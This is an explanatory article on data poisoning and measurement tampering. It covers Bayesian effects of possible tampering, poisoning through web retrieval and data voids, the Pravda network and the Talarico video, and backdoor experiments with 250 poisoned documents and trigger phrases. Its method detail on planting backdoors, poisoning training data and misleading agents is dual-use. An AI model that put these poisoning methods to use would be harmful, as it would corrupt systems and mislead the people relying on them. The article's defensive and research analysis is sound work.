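# Data poisoning and falsified measurements as ways to influence what people believe

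## How can corrupted data change what someone believes?

Data poisoning is deliberately putting false or crafted material into an AI model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Measurement tampering is changing what an instrument, test or record reports without changing what it is meant to measure. Both can change people's beliefs without anyone speaking to them. A minister deciding on a flood barrier or a doctor choosing a lung treatment relies on a chain of evidence rather than direct observation. The chain runs from an event through an instrument, a record, an analysis and a report to the person who acts. The attacker may be a state, an official, a gambler, an activist, an insider or an AI system.

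### From the event to the decision

One false measurement can affect several decisions at once. At an airport, for example, a thermometer measures the air temperature, the weather service stores the reading in a database, a program picks out the day's maximum, and a bulletin publishes it. People who were nowhere near the runway then act on it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the French weather service had complained to the police of tampering at its Paris-Charles de Gaulle station, though nobody had confirmed the cause. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, readings from that station matter for the airport's safe operation and also settle bets, and a firm that certifies weather insurance monitors them for its clients.

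An attacker can intervene at any step between the measurement and the person who reads the result. He can warm the air around a thermometer, so that it accurately records a misleading temperature. Someone with access to the database can overwrite the reading after it arrives. An analyst can leave out stations with inconvenient readings, or an outsider can corrupt the data used to train an analytical model. An official can publish a maximum that no calculation produced. Anyone can put a false figure on a web page that a chatbot may later retrieve.

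Where data is corrupted affects who can catch it. If someone overwrites the published bulletin, an auditor can compare it with the original number, which is still on file. But if someone warms the thermometer, the database, the bulletin and the chatbot's answer all match, because they all copy the same bad reading. This is a shared-source failure, in which several checks that seem separate fail together.

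Changing medical scans before they reach a doctor can cause misdiagnosis. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used deep learning to add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it. The altered scans misled three expert radiologists and a state-of-the-art diagnostic AI. In a covert security test, the researchers also intercepted and changed scans inside a working hospital's network. In a second trial, the radiologists were told about the tampering beforehand, but their misdiagnosis rates were still 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021). Three radiologists are a small sample, but the result shows that even specialists who know to look for tampering can miss it.

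None of those doctors had fallen for a bad argument. A persuader offers reasons, and the listener can check them for flaws and ask what the speaker stands to gain. Tampering differs from persuasion because it changes the evidence people reason from, so a careful person who reasons correctly from the scan in front of her still reaches a false conclusion. Economists study a related problem called "Bayesian persuasion", in which a sender designs the signal that a receiver will see. *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures* (2019) describes a receiver who knows how the sender designed the signal and can allow for it. A victim of hidden tampering doesn't know to do this, and relies on the instrument's ordinary error rates even though they no longer apply.

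Propaganda and data poisoning sometimes overlap. For example, a web page full of false claims is propaganda to the people who read it, and it can also become training data for a model.

### How a language model comes by its facts

Language models are now one of the links between data and what people believe. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports, for instance, that the Pentagon is adopting commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. How developers build such a model affects where false material can enter it.

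A language model is a program that continues text by computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Many of the datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which is more than any staff could read. Predicting the next token doesn't involve checking whether the text is true, so if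 a false sentence turns up often enough, the model learns it as a likely continuation.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Commonly, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. These datasets are small and of higher quality than pretraining data, but developers often collect them from many contributors, who could include an attacker.

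Corrupted data can also reach a model through a separate route, retrieval, in which a search component fetches web pages or company documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that answers a question about a company's net income in one quarter by fetching the company's earnings announcements. Someone who changes the announcement can change the answer without touching the model. Because a language model receives instructions and documents through the same channel, a fetched page can also carry hidden commands. Security researchers call the use of such commands indirect prompt injection.

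A false page affects a model's answers through retrieval only while the page is available and the search component selects it. If the model absorbed the false material in pretraining, it remains in the parameters after the page is gone, until later training weakens it or the developer replaces the model.

### What the attacker wants, and what he needs

An attacker may want someone to hold a particular false belief, such as that a certain patient has cancer. He may settle for making the readings or the model's answers generally unreliable, or he may want people to stop trusting readings that are true. Long before language models, the military writers Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig made a similar distinction between misleading deception, which leaves the opponent "very certain and very wrong" in the words of War on the Rocks, and deception that increases ambiguity. A US Army manual quoted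 by the Federation of American Scientists lists delay and "operational paralysis" among the effects of increasing ambiguity, and paralysis may be enough for someone who profits from inaction.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive ones, which label or forecast, and generative ones, which produce text or images. The attacker's goal may be an integrity violation, which makes a system produce the output the attacker wants, or an availability breakdown, which stops people from using the system reliably. The taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, which extract secrets, and, for generative systems, misuse, which means getting round a developer's restrictions. Integrity violations are the most relevant to changing what people believe,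 with availability breakdowns close behind.

Two of the capabilities matter most here. Training data control lets the attacker insert or modify some of the material a model learns from. Resource control lets him change documents or web pages that the model will read when it answers. Neither requires breaking into the developer's computers or knowing much about the system. NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system and "black-box" if he knows little or nothing. A person who publishes false pages in the hope that a model will absorb them is close to the black-box end.

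Within data poisoning, the taxonomy distinguishes attacks by what they spoil:

- Availability poisoning degrades a model on nearly everything. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" padded with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. A user who keeps losing real mail will switch such a filter off, which is how general error turns into distrust.
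- Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, is in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one with 250 documents.

Triggerless poisoning changes a model's answers on some subject for everyone who asks. It may matter more than backdoors for influencing beliefs, because ordinary users will never type a secret trigger.

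More precise attacks are also easier to hide. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy tests, because it makes the whole model worse. A backdoored model can pass the same tests because its testers do not know the trigger.

The taxonomy has no category for making people distrust a system that works, and it leaves out most tampering with sensors and records because it starts with the model. In one of its examples, though, an attacker uses false measurements to poison training data. Factories and utilities use trained detectors to spot attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain these detectors on recent data as the plant's behavior gradually changes. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses the real attack.

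### What a possible tamperer does to the arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much damage a small chance of tampering does. Suppose that 10% of towns have a contaminant in their water. An instrument gives a positive reading in 99% of contaminated towns (its sensitivity) and in 1% of clean ones (its false-positive rate). Among 1,000 towns, the 100 contaminated ones produce 99 positives and the 900 clean ones produce 9. So 99 of the 108 positive readings, or 92%, come from contaminated towns.

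Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone has forced the reading to positive, whatever is in the water. Of the 900 clean towns, 45 then give a forced positive, and the rest give about 9 by ordinary error. Contaminated towns still give about 99. The probability of contamination after a positive reading drops to 65%, and the probability that someone forced the reading rises from 5% to 33%.

A better instrument would hardly help. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the reading is if the claim is true than if it is false. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *t* for the chance of tampering, the ratio for a positive reading is

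$$\frac{t+(1-t)s}{t+(1-t)f}\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}$$

The ratio's numerator cannot exceed 1 and its denominator cannot fall below *t*, so at *t* = 0.05 the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however good the instrument. The suspect instrument has a ratio of about 17, compared with 99 for the uncorrupted one. A reader who starts at 10% would reach no more than 69%, even if the instrument were otherwise flawless.

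The natural response is to take a second reading, and its usefulness depends on who could have tampered with both instruments. The table gives the probability of contamination when every instrument reads positive and each has the error rates above.

| Positive readings | Separate 5% chance of tampering with each | One 5% chance of a tamperer who controls all | Chance that this one tamperer was at work |
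|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 33% |
| 2 | 97% | 69% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 67% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 47% | 59% |

When each instrument has a separate risk of tampering, a second positive reading is nearly as informative as it could be. It also lowers the chance that someone forced the first reading from 33% to about 8%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to Bayesian reasoning in forensics, finds the same pattern for witnesses who may lie, with each becoming more credible when they agree. When a third witness contradicts two who agree, trust in the two falls to 83% and trust in the dissenter is 76%, although all three began with the same chance of lying.

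If a single tamperer could be behind all the readings, a second positive raises confidence that the town is contaminated by four percentage points, and further positives lower it. This happens because honest instruments sometimes miss. A hundred honest instruments in a contaminated town would all read positive only 37% of the time, so unanimous positives begin to suggest tampering. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the numerical tests that cryptographers use to check for prime numbers. They find that surprisingly low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very difficult to reach. For some of the cryptographic tests, earlier analyses had underestimated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2<sup>80</sup>.

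All of this assumes the reader knows the 5% figure and uses it. A reader who has never considered tampering goes to 92% after a forced reading, when she should have stayed at 10%. An attacker trying to plant a particular false belief hopes for this error.

An attacker who wants people to distrust accurate readings can use the same formula by spreading rumours of tampering, without touching any instrument. If the water is contaminated and the instrument has not been tampered with, a reader who puts the chance of tampering at 20% will raise her estimate of the probability of contamination to only 35% after a positive reading. If she puts the chance of tampering at 50%, her estimate will reach only 18%, barely above where it started. Someone who suspects only forced positives has no reason to doubt a negative reading, which still lowers the probability of contamination to about 0.1%. A polluter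 who spreads the story that the instruments always read high can therefore discredit positive readings and still cite negative ones as evidence that the water is clean.

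## How do false web pages reach a chatbot's answers through search?

Retrieval is the quickest way for an outsider to change a chatbot's answers, since they only have to publish a page and wait for a search engine to pick it up. AI search tools have repeated false claims from Russian propagandists, a Reddit group and, according to the FBI, a pair of fraudsters. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether propagandists cause it or merely benefit from gaps in what reliable sources have published.

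### From the question to the answer

A chatbot with web access first turns the user's question into search queries. For *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?*, Bansal (2025) interviewed a worker who checks the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. The worker said the system sometimes searches for the user's exact words and sometimes rephrases the question and splits it into several searches, a few of them entirely off topic.

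The search engine then ranks the matching pages. It tends to favour established sites and, for news, recent pages. The model receives the text of a handful of the matching pages and writes an answer, usually with links to some of them.

No one checks a page against the facts at any point. The system relies on reliable pages outranking unreliable ones, and on the model detecting when pages conflict. Both safeguards fail in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little and unreliable ones dominate the results, because a false page there has no competitor to outrank and no other page contradicts it. Someone reading an ordinary list of search results might notice that it contains only blogs and forums. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, point out that a chatbot's single, fluent answer hides this clue.

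A false claim can appear in a chatbot's answers as soon as the search engine has indexed the page, which may take only hours for a busy site. The search company or the chatbot's developer can act just as quickly by blocking the site, so that the next answer no longer draws on it. But blocking works poorly when the claim is on Reddit or Wikipedia, which developers want to keep, or when the publisher can open new sites faster than anyone can list them.

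### One page on an empty subject

To find out how little an attacker needs, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless falsehoods about which the web had little or no information, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one web page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% included the invented content or at least a link to it.

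The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference:

| Site that hosted the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, but submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, and left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini drew far more on the established site, while ChatGPT used pages on new sites about as often as pages on the old one, provided Google had indexed them. Falsehoods were most likely to reach the chatbots' answers when they were tied to a breaking news event, and least likely when the question assumed a conspiracy, perhaps because such questions triggered the chatbots' safeguards. Marketers now sell advice on writing pages that chatbots will cite, which they call "generative engine optimisation". Guerra and colleagues tested writing features taken from research on this practice and found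 that they made no large difference.

Users could not reliably keep the invented content out of answers by choosing a particular chatbot or asking in a sceptical tone. Sceptical questions made a warning more likely, but only 40 of the 149 answers that drew on a planted page expressed any doubt about it. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated invented material without a caveat.

The experiment favoured the attacker because every question contained the invented term or premise. This assumes that somebody has already led the user to look it up, for instance by praising a made-up supplement in a parents' forum. The pages were slow to take effect. Google indexed the pages it knew about within two days, but AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, took ten days to reach the established site, and the researchers waited until day 25 for the answers to settle. An attacker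 who wants results within hours probably needs a claim that is already spreading on a large platform.

### The Pravda network and the quarrel over its effect

The Pravda network is the largest known effort to fill the web with material of this kind. It consists of nearly 300 websites, by Decode39's count, that pose as news outlets and automatically republish pro-Kremlin claims. The Czech news portal Centrum.cz reports that they publish more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which no human has ever read. It also reports that Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea whom the European Union sanctioned in July 2025, founded the network.

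Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the network's German edition. Centrum.cz reports that she counted over 800,000 articles in three years and traced 80% of the sources to Telegram channels, some of them belonging to Russian state media. She concluded that the articles were meant mainly for chatbots, which is a reasonable guess because the publisher has almost no readers. But the publisher may instead have wanted to impress a sponsor. The people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and an enormous article count would help them do so even if no chatbot used the articles.

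NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, started the argument in March 2025 when it claimed in the headline of an audit that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. The Daily Declaration (2025) gives one of the questions: "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots said he had, and one cited three articles in support.

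A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the falsehood and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five from NewsGuard's audit, wrote five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and added three about falsehoods that major news organisations had already debunked. All 34 citations came from the first ten questions. The chatbots found better pages on well-covered subjects, so an auditor who asks about more of those subjects will report a lower rate.

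The mix of questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Each question produced 32 answers, so the five from NewsGuard produced 160. Even if all 21 supporting answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been only 13%. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were not in the second study, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The companies may also have changed their products in the meantime, and the five borrowed questions may have been easier than the ones left out.

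How the two teams classified answers probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of lumping together answers that repeated a claim as true and answers that called it disinformation. In their own data, only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used the link to support a falsehood. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to known disinformation. Counting every answer that cited the network would therefore give a figure more than eight times as high as counting only endorsements. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding rules, so outsiders can't redo its count.

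Their own scheme errs in the other direction because it has only two categories, supporting and not supporting. About ten of the answers that cited Pravda presented the matter as "conflicting reports". A reader new to the subject would think the falsehood might well be true, yet such an answer counts as a success if it doesn't confirm the claim.

Chatbots' answers also depend on how a question is phrased. In a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested each claim with three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wanted disinformation written. Answers to the third kind measure how willing a chatbot is to help a propagandist, and are little guide to what an ordinary user will read. If NewsGuard pooled the same three kinds of prompt in 2025, its 33% figure combines the risk of chatbots helping propagandists with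 the risk of their misinforming ordinary users.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, explain their results better than "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods in the hope that chatbots will absorb them. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only on obscure ones. However, successful grooming would produce the same pattern, because a propagandist who floods the web will succeed first on subjects that nobody else has written about. Guerra and colleagues deliberately created data voids and then filled them. Alyukov and colleagues concede that an attacker can do this, but they still think that data voids deserve more attention than foreign manipulation. Their evidence does support the narrower claim that the Pravda network had little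 success where good sources existed.

Neither audit can show how often real users receive such answers, because only the companies know what people ask. The two teams also could not see how a claim had reached a model. A link to a Pravda page is good evidence of retrieval, but when a chatbot repeats a falsehood without a link, the claim may have come from a search or from pretraining, or the model may have generated it without any source.

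### Later audits

Tests in 2026 have mostly found failure rates between those two figures, though no two teams measured quite the same thing. Centrum.cz reported that when NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, the chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two cases.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. This time the method was public. The researchers took 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. Answers that met only some of these criteria were "muddled", and NPR counted them as failures. Even by this strict standard, six popular chatbots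 debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also checked what people would have found without a chatbot, which the earlier audits had not done. It searched the first page of results from four search engines for cases where every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines failed this way more often than chatbots left a claim entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk false claims most of the time. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore protect people somewhat better against state propaganda, but anyone who reads only the summary may be worse off.

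Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. But readers can miss such context. In one answer, Meta AI attributed to the French magazine Le Point a story the magazine had never published, about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. Only in the sixth paragraph did it mention that it could find no official confirmation, and many people would have stopped reading after the first.

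Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models with questions based on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. The models rejected or debunked the claim in 52% of answers. Another 16.6% of answers endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned outlet was involved. OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested a since-retired model that only developers could use, and Mistral drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished assistant. These are fair objections to reading the figures as a measure of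 what the public sees, but they don't explain why any model would accept an article making such a claim as evidence.

All these findings fit a working paper, cited by NPR, in which University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack reports that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. A network of sites can make this problem worse by repeating the same claim, so that many sources appear to agree. According to Decode39, NewsGuard put to Anthropic's Claude the false claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross a river into Hungary to escape the draft. Eleven Pravda sites had published the claim. If a model retrieves several of those pages, they appear to corroborate one another, although every copy comes from the same Russian influence operation.

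### The Talarico video

The clearest recent case began with a video posted online on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas. In it, a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

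Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for using fake whistleblowers. Meduza (2026) reports that Western officials believe Russian military intelligence backs the group. It adds that the Foundation to Battle Injustice may produce some of the group's content.

The next morning NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The pages linked under the AI Overview did not mention the matter, so a user could not have used them to check the answer. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews had no support in the pages cited.

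The question could easily mislead a system that relies on whatever text it finds, because somebody had, in a narrow sense, accused Talarico, in a video that hundreds of thousands of people had seen. A good answer would have added that the accusation came from a single unverified clip and that no news organisation had confirmed it. A system could have worked that out on the first morning from the absence of other sources.

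Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) is dated 21 October, the same day as NewsGuard's test, and reports that the real man whose name was used said he was not the person in the video. When AFP repeated the test after other fact-checkers had also debunked the clip, the tools cited the fact-checks, because the search component now had more reliable pages to retrieve.

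Neither company answered NewsGuard at first. Google later told AFP that its systems had "quickly updated" to bring up the latest reporting. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when the question was first asked, and that Copilot identified the claim as fabricated once there was more. Microsoft's reply fairly describes a data void. But in the last two weeks of an election, a false answer may reach some voters even if it is corrected within a day or two, and neither company told AFP how many people had asked in the meantime.

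Brandt doubts that the group was aiming at chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. Chatbots have also repeated false information without any foreign operation. Bansal writes that after the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the chatbot Grok claimed that he was "fine and active", and an AI Overview misidentified someone as a potential suspect. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told her that models used to decline to answer such questions or mention that their information was out of date, but now draw on whatever is on the web. Bansal reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later.

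### Pranksters and fraudsters

An attacker doesn't need the resources of a state. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, founded in January 2026, whose members post nonsense for AI companies to collect. In one coordinated effort, they claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after being bitten by a 205-year-old vice president. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary included the false date and cause of death when people asked whether the president was dead, but left out the absurd details that showed the posts were a joke. The summary now appears to be correct. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire.

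Fraudsters also exploit this weakness for money. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI alleges an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, using manipulated AI Overviews that presented him as a professional American football player. A private person's name is a data void because hardly anyone else has a reason to write about them.

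### Misleading an AI agent with true posts

All of these cases depended on a false statement, which a fact-checker could in principle find and refute. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that an attacker does not need one. They studied AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task with little supervision. These agents had to read a social media feed and report to a user on what had happened.

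The researchers collected old Twitter posts about six public events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney siege, and 1,090 rumours that circulated at the time. For each rumour, an AI system selected true material and arranged it into a feed of posts that made the rumour seem likely without stating it as fact. The system also checked every post against the original records. An agent read the feed and wrote down its conclusions and its confidence in them. The researchers then showed it the rumour for the first time and asked whether the feed supported it. They tested each of 14 models five times on every rumour.

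Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The average was 74% for proprietary models and 70% for models whose parameters are public. In the Charlie Hebdo case, one post placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and another reported his death, and an agent concluded that he had been the first victim. In the Sydney case, an agent took a count of 13 people near the word "hostages" to be a count of 13 hostages. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the agent accepted the rumour with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more in at least half of all runs.

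The arrangement of the posts mattered a great deal. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure achieved 77% acceptance, compared with 27% when a single prompt did all the selecting and writing. In a separate test on feeds that had proved misleading, removing the most influential post changed the agent's verdict in about 16% of cases, compared with 5% for removing another post at random. When the researchers moved the influential posts into ordinary news feeds about the same event, the rumours became no more convincing on average.

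Second opinions helped little because the agents had all read the same feed. When a majority of five agents had to agree, the groups of models still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours. A separate model that acted as judge, and could read both the feed and all five reports, accepted 58% to 70%.

These percentages have several limitations. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so an agent that accepted one had gone beyond its evidence but was not necessarily wrong. It is also easier to agree that a feed *supports* a claim than to assert that the claim is true. The agents saw only the feed and could not look anything up. Most of the 14 models were small or old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the newest, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

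Hu and colleagues also tested a defence in which another model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim on its own or only makes it more plausible. If the feed strongly favours a claim that no single post establishes, the agent gets a warning and may answer "uncertain". With this defence, the share of correct decisions rose by 6 to 29 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test.

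However, the test contained 158 rumours and only 80 true claims, and an agent was correct whenever it declined to accept a rumour, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored 66%. With the warnings, the four models scored between 68% and 77% in the version with fictional names, and less with real ones. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from agents accepting fewer claims of any kind. The labelling model found a post that directly established the claim in only 39% of the feeds about true claims, so a conclusion that properly follows from several posts together will often trigger the same warning as a rumour.

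## How many false documents does it take to change a model, and what changes?

About 250 documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes write gibberish after a secret trigger. Getting a model to state a false fact to everyone who asks is a different task, and researchers who managed it used far more false text or a much smaller training set. Even then, a model could repeat the falsehood whenever someone asked directly and still act on the truth in most decisions. Some models also gave the right answer but made worse decisions.

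### How repetition moves a probability

Each time a model trains on the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", the algorithm raises the score that determines the probability of "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". The increase is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave "Berlin", so a less expected word gets a larger increase. Training on sentences that end in "Paris" raises the score for "Paris" by the same rule, which makes "Berlin" less likely.

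Suppose the model sees the false ending *a* times, the true ending *b* times, and no other ending. The pushes cancel out when the probability of the false ending is

$$p_{\text{false}}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the training data contains 250 false sentences and 100,000 true ones on a subject, the probability of the false ending settles at about 0.25%. With only ten true sentences, it settles at about 96%. The formula doesn't include the amount of text on other subjects. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because their scores all depend on the same parameters, so training on one sentence also changes the scores of related ones. Training may also stop long before the probabilities settle.

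The formula may explain why a backdoor takes fewer false documents than poisoning without a trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody else has written, which makes *b* close to zero. Without a trigger, the attacker has to compete with everything true that people have written on the subject. This is easy in a data void, where little has been written, but hard for a well-documented fact such as the capital of France.

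### 250 documents and a burst of gibberish

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could publish that much, and the number of documents needed would keep growing as developers trained on more text.

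Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

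Researchers checked whether poisoning had created a backdoor by comparing what a model wrote with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. A reader would notice the damage from a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it.

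Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

The count matters more than the share because extra clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same step, the attack needed more samples in total, which gives this explanation some support.

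The pattern held for two other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

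### Why 250 documents cannot implant just any belief

The result spread quickly, and some accounts made it sound broader than it was. In Fortune's newsletter, Nolan (2025) wrote that a very small number of malicious files can teach a model to behave "in unexpected or harmful ways" after a trigger. The experiments don't support the claim that anyone with 250 web pages can make a chatbot believe whatever they like, though readers could easily infer it from that description.

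The pretraining experiments made models produce gibberish in response to a secret trigger, so they did not implant a false claim. Souly and colleagues measured the effect in base models. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

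Backdoors can also fade. When the researchers trained the German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few runs to explain the differences.

The study is still relevant to false facts because it shows that the poisoned share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. For an attack without a trigger, the formula above suggests that the amount of false text needed depends on the amount of true text on the same subject. An attacker might need a handful of pages for an obscure claim and an impossibly large number for a famous one. Souly and colleagues did not test this prediction.

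### False facts without a trigger

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether false beliefs planted in pretraining would survive post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models, assuming the attacker had no access to this stage.

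For the triggerless attack, the researchers chose 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, for example whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers. The poisoned documents were conversations in which an assistant always gave the attacker's answer. When tested on questions kept out of the training data, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did on both kinds of comparison. One poisoned model with 7 billion parameters replied that Texas was smaller than California and invented an area for each state.

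A gibberish trigger and a trigger for revealing private instructions still worked after post-training. A trigger meant to switch off safety training no longer measurably worked, although it still made the model's answers degenerate. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues did not try to plant false beliefs at that lower dose, so we know that 0.1% was enough but not what the minimum is. If they divided the poison evenly among the 100 comparisons, about a million tokens supported each false answer, more than twice as many as the 250 gibberish documents contained in total.

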